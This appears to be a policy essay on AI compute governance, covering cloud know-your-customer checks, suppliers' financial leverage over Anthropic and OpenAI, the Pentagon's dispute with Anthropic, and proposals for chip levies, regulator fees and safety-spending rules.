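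Identifying the real owner of a company is difficult even for banks. Egan and Heim hoped a new federal register of company owners would help from 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changing banks' ownership checks, including how often banks collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Cloud providers checking for hidden Chinese parent companies will face the same difficulty with shell companies, and they have much less experience than banks.

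Banking rules also have international support. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and its members treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. No equivalent exists for compute, so the November rule relies on American threats. Those threats may work as long as other countries need American chips.

### Providers that own part of a lab, or run one

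Some of the customers that matter most for safety have close financial ties to their cloud providers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both sides profit from rapid progress.

A provider that owns part of a lab can easily lose more by reporting a violation than by risking a fine for silence. If it owns 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion, and reporting would lower the lab's value by 1%, the provider would lose $1 billion on paper. The expected fine for silence in the earlier example was $30 million, so the provider would stay silent even if it were certain of the violation. It might still report if it expected the truth to come out later and do more damage. A part-owner has some interest in catching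 a serious problem early, but less in reporting a breach it thinks is harmless.

A conflict of interest can also lead a cloud provider to misuse reporting rules against a customer that competes with it. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic but also competes with it. A reporting duty would give Google an official reason to study when a rival trains its models and how much compute it uses. Google could report trivial breaches to slow the rival down, or pass what it learned to its own researchers. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a separate compliance team to send the reports straight to the government.

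When Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, there is no outside customer to check. Its cloud business could keep records on its AI lab, but both answer to the same chief executive. Meta is in a similar position because it builds data centres mainly for its own use. Egan and Heim thought a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme should eventually cover in-house compute, but that the government would probably need new authority to extend it that far. The October 2023 executive order covered in-house training by requiring developers to report their own runs, but that duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

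Without an outside check, self-reporting depends on the company's honesty and the risk of a leak. Egan and Heim suggest financial rewards for whistleblowers, and Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and a register of advanced chips. The register would let a government compare the chips a company has bought with the clusters it has declared.

Power meters could make inspections cheaper. A company might say a data centre only serves customers, but secretly use it for a 90-day training run, disguised as well as possible. If inspectors metered the site on ten random days a year, and had an 87% chance of detecting the run on each metered day when it was active, they would have about a 91% chance of discovering it. These figures apply simulation results to real data centres, so they are optimistic. The method also assumes that all the chips work in step, and a lab might organise training differently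 to avoid detection.

This kind of metering would be most useful for checking a promise not to train at a particular site, for example during an agreed pause. It would be much less useful at a site where a lab openly trains models all year, because inspectors would need access to the lab itself to find out which model it was training and how capable that model was.

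## What power do suppliers hold over the labs?

A cloud company that won't report a lab to the government could still impose conditions on it. The suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic have few formal rights over how either lab is run, but could seriously damage them by withholding chips. In 2023 Microsoft helped reverse an OpenAI board decision without a vote on it. There is much less evidence that suppliers use this power to make labs safer, and the clearest example is a social media post by Elon Musk.

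### Who owns and supplies whom

After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the listing price. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compares these purchases with what Anthropic buys from the same companies.

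Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after an October 2025 restructuring, but only the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). OpenAI then announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, at a valuation that would give them stakes of roughly 6% and 4% (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Sales to Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Sales to OpenAI |
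|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, plus notes that could raise it to 23.6% | At least $110 billion by 2036 | Up to $50 billion invested | Cloud contract of $38 billion, since expanded |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | None known | Some cloud capacity |
| Microsoft | $1 billion bought at the listing | At least $47.2 billion by 2033 | About 27% in 2025 | $250 billion agreed in 2025 |
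| Nvidia | $10 billion bought at the listing | Chips, mostly through cloud companies | $30 billion invested | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| SpaceX | None known | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | None known | None known |

Outsiders can't easily trace all these links. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in their 2026 filings in only four of these relationships.

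### Shares without votes

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which has the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. If a holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Unrelated buyers of Amazon's shares would therefore generally be able to vote, but the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would still outvote them.

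Suppliers can't appoint Anthropic's directors either. *Anthropic follow the money* (alimcforever) cites documents from Google's antitrust trial showing that Google did not even have a board observer, who attends meetings without voting.

A large shareholder can still threaten to sell, but the threat is not very believable from Amazon, because a falling price would also reduce the value of the Anthropic shares it had not yet sold. Amazon has 1.94 billion shares, about twice as many as Anthropic sold to the public in its listing. Selling them quickly would lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

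### Investments that return as revenue

Critics call these deals circular because labs spend part of their suppliers' investment on the suppliers' products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's cloud. At Amazon Web Services' operating margin of 39%, the cloud company would record $10 billion of revenue and $3.9 billion of operating profit, so its stake in the lab would effectively cost $6.1 billion.

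When suppliers invest in labs that then buy their compute, demand for compute can look stronger than it is, but these investments cover a limited part of the total spending. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, or 16% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. For Google, the figures are about $33 billion and 27%. Anthropic will need customers or other investors to cover the rest.

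### Pressure through contracts

Some of this financing gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contract. Delaying a model for safety could make Anthropic miss a target, even if Google had no opinion about the delay. Anthropic now has enough cash to manage without the money, but a poorer lab might not.

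Broadcom, which leases AI chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. This appears to be the lease that costs about $125 billion over five years, so the notes could cover about a third of it. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, a $10 billion debt would grow to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19.0 billion at the higher one.

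A supplier that is also a lender gains influence when the borrower is in trouble. The workplace evidence on creditor control suggests that this may be bad for safety.

### Who gets scarce chips?

Anthropic turned to SpaceX in May 2026 because it was short of compute. Amodei said revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter, but the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

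Anthropic and SpaceX have since greatly expanded their agreement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. The original price was $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December.

Either side can still end the deal's two agreements with 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice until January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore start losing capacity in early April 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short contract term and might need the compute back if supply became very tight, as The Next Web reported in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

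Anthropic depends heavily on SpaceX for compute. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that accounted for about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, which is half of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter. If Anthropic lost SpaceX as a supplier and its sales fell in proportion to its compute spending, it would lose about $8.6 billion of revenue a quarter.

The actual loss would probably be smaller. Anthropic could cut training before it cut service to customers, and SpaceX's capacity seems expensive, so it probably makes up less than half of Anthropic's chips. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could withdraw before the replacement capacity is ready.

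A supplier can also hurt a lab without cancelling anything, such as by delivering chips a month late or offering the newest ones to someone else first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may prioritize their own needs or competitors they have invested in. During a shortage, Anthropic would struggle to prove that a late delivery was deliberate.

### Cloud stores and rival models

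Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with cloud companies. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee, and Anthropic says they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google and Amazon also sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the same customers.

Suppose one cloud company handles a third of these sales and stops offering Claude. If half of the affected customers didn't buy it from another seller, Anthropic would lose about 7% of its revenue. Claude is on the three largest clouds, according to an Anthropic announcement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), so no single cloud company can shut it out of the market. A cloud company could more easily promote its own model or undercut Claude's price, which would give Anthropic another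 reason to hurry.

### How Microsoft helped to bring back Altman

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, but it had no seat on the board. When the directors dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public announcement.

Without needing a vote, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced within three days that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join them, saying that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house. If the employees had left, OpenAI's directors would have kept legal authority over a company with almost no staff.

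Microsoft was only one cause of the revolt. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and staff were about to sell OpenAI shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Many employees might have threatened to quit anyway, but Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to carry out.

OpenAI's board accused Altman of a lack of candour and named no specific danger, so this is not a clear case of a supplier overturning a safety decision. But the same pressure would probably work against a board that did act for safety reasons. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, then gave it up in July 2024 while antitrust regulators were examining the partnership.

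### What the later deals changed

Microsoft's contracts gave it more formal power over OpenAI than its board seat did. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure in 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

OpenAI still faced limits on where it could sell. Its chief revenue officer complained in April 2026 that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among businesses, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the next renegotiation to OpenAI's plans to sell through another cloud company. index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* says the new terms removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over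 OpenAI's agreement with Amazon.

Since that April deal, OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

OpenAI's board also lost some power. Under the original partnership, it could decide that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would deny Microsoft any rights to that technology. The board could in principle have used this to keep a very powerful system from a commercial partner. According to Lockwood's summary, the 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any such decision. The 2026 agreement removed the AGI clause altogether.

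Microsoft would find it harder to repeat what it did in 2023, because OpenAI is much larger and buys compute from several companies. Some of Microsoft's influence has passed to Amazon and Nvidia.

### How the Pentagon pressed Anthropic

A government can also pressure a lab by telling other companies not to deal with it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

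Hegseth had first threatened a much broader ban, saying on February 27 that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, so the ban could have deprived Anthropic of its chips, much of its computing capacity and 44% of its sales.

The formal restrictions are narrower, covering only the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A contractor can still use Claude in its other business. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

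Microsoft, Google and Amazon chose to keep selling Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. The three companies and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which is worth up to $9 billion, while Anthropic has promised Amazon alone at least $110 billion. The cloud companies have other government business to protect, but they would have lost a great deal by abandoning Anthropic.

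The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August a judge in California called one designation unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

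*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised. The Pentagon was in effect worried about a supplier's power over its customer. The ruling could discourage other labs from building firm limits into models they sell to the government.

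On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

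### Have suppliers ever demanded more safety?

Musk publicly attached a condition to SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, writing that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the condition was not in the press release and may not be in the contract.

Musk also said that before agreeing to the lease, he spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they tried to make Claude good for humanity. In posts quoted by Willison, he promised compute to AI companies that are "taking the right steps". This may be the closest any supplier has come to publicly making compute depend on safety.

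The condition is too vague to be a useful safety rule. It has no definition of harm and no designated judge. From 2027 SpaceX will be able to leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so the condition would add legal power only if it allowed a faster exit. Musk also runs a competing lab, xAI, which has a worse safety record than Anthropic on most outside measures. If he took the compute back, nobody could easily tell whether he was worried about humanity or wanted the chips for his own models.

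OpenAI and its supplier Microsoft set up a joint safety board that had to approve major releases. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

Cloud companies have cut off customers over their conduct. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because Parler was not removing violent posts, and the site was offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, and losing it hardly affected Amazon's revenue.

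A supplier that wanted to improve safety could write a narrower condition into its contracts. For example, it could require an outside evaluation before a lab received the chips for its next large training run, and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. The lab would then know what it had to do, and a supplier with its own models would find it harder to misuse the condition against a rival.

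### What suppliers would lose

Suppliers would lose a lot of money in a serious fight with a lab. If Anthropic's shares fell by 10% from the listing price, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on its shares and notes, and Google about $15 billion on its shares. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments, more than twice its operating income for the third quarter. Most of those gains came from its Anthropic stake. A cloud company that publicly punished Anthropic for unsafe behaviour would be putting one of its own most valuable investments at risk.

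Losing Anthropic's business would matter much less to Amazon than to SpaceX. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $2.75 billion a quarter over ten years, about 6% of AWS's current quarterly revenue. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That share would rise to nearly half if Anthropic paid the full monthly rate and SpaceX's other sales stayed the same.

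SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily shift the capacity to other customers or its own models. That seems believable during a shortage, when other labs also want chips. In a glut, SpaceX would have to find a new buyer for about $37 billion of compute a year, and Anthropic, which can also end the contract, could threaten to leave unless it got a lower price. Anthropic would have less bargaining power with Amazon and Google, because those contracts are take-or-pay.

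Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so they are unlikely to cut it off, even over a real safety problem. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and, as a competitor, would have the most to gain from cutting it off.

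## Could chip levies or spending rules pay for safety?

Suppliers have little reason to pay for safety, so some researchers have asked whether governments should make the industry pay. A chip levy would tax the most profitable layer of the industry, while a spending rule would require each lab to devote a minimum share of its money or compute to safety. Even a small levy could raise more than all current safety funding outside the labs. A spending rule could redirect even more resources, but regulators would struggle to check that labs used them for safety.

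### How much is worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats AI, like a pandemic, as a risk of death that spending can reduce. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, and counting only people alive today, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

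In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

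The 15.8% figure doesn't fit the inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods.

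Correcting the mismatch has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Recommended spending is then 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk of extinction, 8.3% for 5%, and nothing for 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The corrected model therefore still supports heavy spending at those estimates, but not at the 1% risk he calls conservative.

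All these results depend on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody has measured. The sums are also far more than the field, already short of researchers, could use soon. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, which is over 100 times current funding for safety work outside the labs and almost as much as Nvidia's operating profit at its latest annual rate.

Jones ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

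### What would a 1% levy raise, and from whom?

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, a 1% levy would raise about $4.3 billion a year, more than twice the highest estimate of outside safety funding in 2026. A 0.5% levy would roughly match that estimate.

Nvidia would pay a chip levy to the government, but it might recover some of it from buyers. The amount it recovers depends on whether chips are scarce.

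Suppose a chip costs $25 to make, nobody would buy it at $175, and each $1 off the price brings one more sale. During a shortage Nvidia can get only 60 chips made, so it sells them at $115, the price at which 60 buyers want one. A levy of $10 a chip doesn't change what those buyers will pay. If Nvidia raised the price to $125, ten chips would go unsold, so it keeps the price at $115 and bears the whole levy.

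This assumes that Nvidia already charges as much as buyers will pay. A seller with a long waiting list may be charging less. If so, it could add the levy to its price and still sell every chip.

Now suppose Nvidia can make as many chips as it likes and has no competitors. It makes the most profit by selling 75 chips at $100 each. The table shows what happens under a fixed levy and under a percentage levy.

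| | No levy | $10 per chip | 10% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to buyers | $100 | $105 | $101.39 |
| Chips sold | 75 | 70 | 73.6 |
| Money raised | – | $700 | $746 |
| Nvidia's lost profit | – | $725 | $748 |
| Buyers' loss | – | $363 | $103 |

Nvidia passes on half of the fixed levy to buyers, but its profit still falls by more than the levy raises because it also sells fewer chips. The percentage levy raises more money and harms buyers less. It works more like a tax on profit, since most of the price is profit.

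These results depend on straight-line demand. If a 1% price rise instead cut sales by the same percentage at every price, a monopolist with the same costs and the same $100 starting price would respond to the $10 levy by raising its price by $40. So Nvidia could bear almost all of the levy, or the levy could cost buyers much more than it raised. A government should look for evidence on demand before setting a high rate.

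Any part of a chip levy that Nvidia passed on to customers would reach many companies other than frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. A hospital that uses AI to analyse scans would therefore also pay, although the hospital adds little to the risk of a catastrophe.

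The economist Brian Albrecht calls a compute tax "a REALLY dumb idea" and argues that anyone who cares about output or total welfare should avoid it. Bayesian Investor's *Compute tax* (2026) replies that he is answering a different question. It concedes that a compute tax would waste a lot, and defends the tax only for an emergency in which ordinary taxes already raise nearly as much as they can and the government risks a debt spiral.

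Albrecht's objection is strong when chips are plentiful. In the fixed-levy example, Nvidia and its buyers lose $1,088 between them so that the government can collect $700. The objection is much weaker during a shortage, when the levy doesn't change how many chips get made and mostly takes rent. Congress could also pay for safety research out of ordinary taxes, which would avoid the distortion, but the research would compete with everything else in the federal budget.

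### Ways around a levy

Google and Amazon design their own chips, so a levy on Nvidia's sales alone would push labs towards their chips. A levy on every chip sale would still miss the chips Google makes for itself, because they have no sale or price. The government could charge by computing performance, which US export rules already measure. This would also stop sellers from avoiding the levy by cutting a chip's price and charging more for its software. But a charge per unit of performance works like the fixed levy in the table, so it would harm buyers more.

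Companies could also avoid a levy by building data centres abroad. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a 1% levy adds $400. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts for five years, that is equivalent to raising the price of their electricity by about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few companies would move a data centre for that. A 10% levy would be equivalent to a rise of about 6 cents, which could easily determine where a company builds.

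The US government already collects its share of H200 sales to China through an import tariff. It could collect a small levy the same way on chips that enter the country, but chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia would not be covered unless the law also taxed Nvidia's foreign sales.

A levy would also tie the research budget to chip sales. If researchers recommended slowing AI development and the government agreed, sales might fall, reducing the researchers' funding. A reserve fund large enough to cover several years of research would reduce this problem.

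### Fees that pay for a regulator

A regulator costs much less than a research field, and other industries already pay for their regulators through fees. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. Nuclear plant owners pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission roughly $5 million a year for each reactor, and fees cover nearly all of that agency's budget.

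Critics worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The drug fees are the better test, because Congress introduced them in 1992 in exchange for faster reviews, and the FDA renegotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed their data. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster access to new drugs saved more years of life than any extra unsafe drugs could have taken away. Even if Carpenter is right, the harm came from the deadlines, which a fee system could leave out.

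Nuclear regulators have also been too lenient, but fees are an unlikely cause. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had largely wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The owner would have owed the commission the same annual fee whether or not the plant shut down early.

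The risk is greater when a company chooses who inspects it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked their work. The auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

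AI auditing in the United States is starting out closer to the old Gujarat system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. If developers paid the same fees into a common fund and the government assigned the auditors, the industry would still pay for the audits.

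The three main federal AI bills of 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress could fund the regulator from ordinary taxes, as it does the existing AI standards centre, or from fees. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so an application fee like the one for new drugs would suit it. An annual charge on each large developer would better suit the FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three.

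Either kind of fee would be cheap for the largest labs. If the regulator cost $200 million a year, twice the combined budget of the British and American AI institutes, and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. Anthropic earns that much revenue in less than three hours. The same fee would be a serious expense for a small developer, so Congress might set it in proportion to revenue or compute. But a flat fee has the advantage of not discouraging AI use. Tsoy notes that businesses use less AI when they are charged for each unit, but not when they pay a fixed subscription, and the same is true of taxes.

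### Making labs spend the money themselves

A spending rule avoids the need to collect money and hand it out as grants. It also keeps safety work inside the labs, where researchers can study the most capable models before release. But the labs choose the projects and decide what to publish.

Yoshua Bengio and 24 other researchers argued in *Science* in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on rough labels for each job. That share would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third, unless much of the company's other work counted as ethical use.

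AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more detailed plan, which would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The limits are mainly meant to slow AI development, but they would also fund a lot of safety research. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, 25% would be about $10 billion a year. Even if only 5% went to safety research, that would be worth $2 billion a year, as much as all the safety funding outside the labs.

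Each minimum has loopholes. A lab could count an outside company as a customer, let it generate training data with the lab's models, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. The rule also needs a clear definition of a lab's total compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything that went into a system before its final version. Otherwise, a lab could reduce its required safety share by leaving out early experiments.

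A government could set a minimum performance standard for product safety and let companies decide how much to spend on meeting it. In Tsoy's model, such standards raise safety investment, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

### What counts as safety research?

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make models follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn them into products people would pay for. A method that keeps an AI agent following its instructions would prevent some accidents and make the agent more useful. A lab under a 25% rule could relabel such projects as safety research and change little else.

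An auditor would struggle to catch this, because the lab knows much more about its own research and many projects serve both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests checking whether the lab has published the work rather than judging its purpose. By default, the lab would have to publish all code and results from its safety compute. If it used that compute to make its models more capable, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every rival.

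But if labs have to publish, they will hesitate to use their best models and methods in safety experiments, and the experiments that use them are probably the most useful. The plan would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built. Its safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the results were good. That caution seems right, since nobody has tried such a rule on a frontier lab.

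The AI Futures Project also mentions letting labs meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety groups. This would make relabelling much harder.

### Who should give up compute?

A lab with a fixed supply of chips has to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Li Gan's paper examines which choice harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. Gan models one lab under a regulator that tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

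The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in Gan's race model, a lab at full speed gets through the dangerous period in 18 months, when its AI surpasses top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so it does more good when done early.

In the main example, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Within that limit, the lab can devote a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 58%. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and then reduces the share, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss of services. Customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models. If the chance at full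 speed is 25%, the declining share cuts it to 14%.

Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. Halving the research share delays the end of that research by only about four months, because the lab's supply of chips keeps growing. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up when it finishes.

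The compute should come from customers if they could use most of the freed chips straight away, because delay would then hurt them a lot. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. In the baseline, the threshold is customers getting 63.5% of the lab's compute after the finish. If more compute has to be given up, some should come from research in any case, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left.

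The answer also changes if research already takes more than 64% of compute, because a small cut to it then causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more suggests capability research as the source of safety funding. But that remainder also covers free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

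### How much of this is assumed?

Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, and most of the important inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | An example from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain |
| Length of the dangerous period | 18 months | The same example |
| Power of safety research | A 12-month pause at the start would cut 75% to 40% | The 40% comes from the same example, but for a different policy |
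| Starting split of compute | 50/5/45 | Assumed |
| Learning without dedicated safety compute | Half of all safety learning at the start | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Illustrative; Anthropic's compute spending grew this fast for a year |
| Danger after the 18 months | None | Assumed |

The assumed effectiveness of safety research affects the headline result most. The sum of the monthly risks falls by about half in both the 75% and the 25% cases, largely because Gan chose a value that makes safety research effective. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore not evidence that safety research works. The last assumption also matters a great deal. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

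The choice between customers and research is more robust in that it doesn't depend on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, but it is sensitive to how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. If that value falls faster than Gan assumes, research should give up compute even when customers could use all the freed chips.

The model leaves out financial effects, which are another reason to take the compute from capability research. Moving 5% of Anthropic's compute from paying customers to safety would cut those customers' compute by nearly a fifth. If sales fell in proportion, the company would lose about $3.1 billion of revenue a quarter, although the compute costs only about $500 million. Taking the same compute from capability research would not reduce sales at first. But a lab that did this alone could fall behind its rivals, so the rule would have to cover them too.

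Under either choice, the labs and their customers would bear the cost of a spending rule. Nvidia and the cloud companies would lose nothing at first, because the labs would still pay for the same chips but use them differently. A chip levy during a shortage is more likely to reduce those companies' profits.
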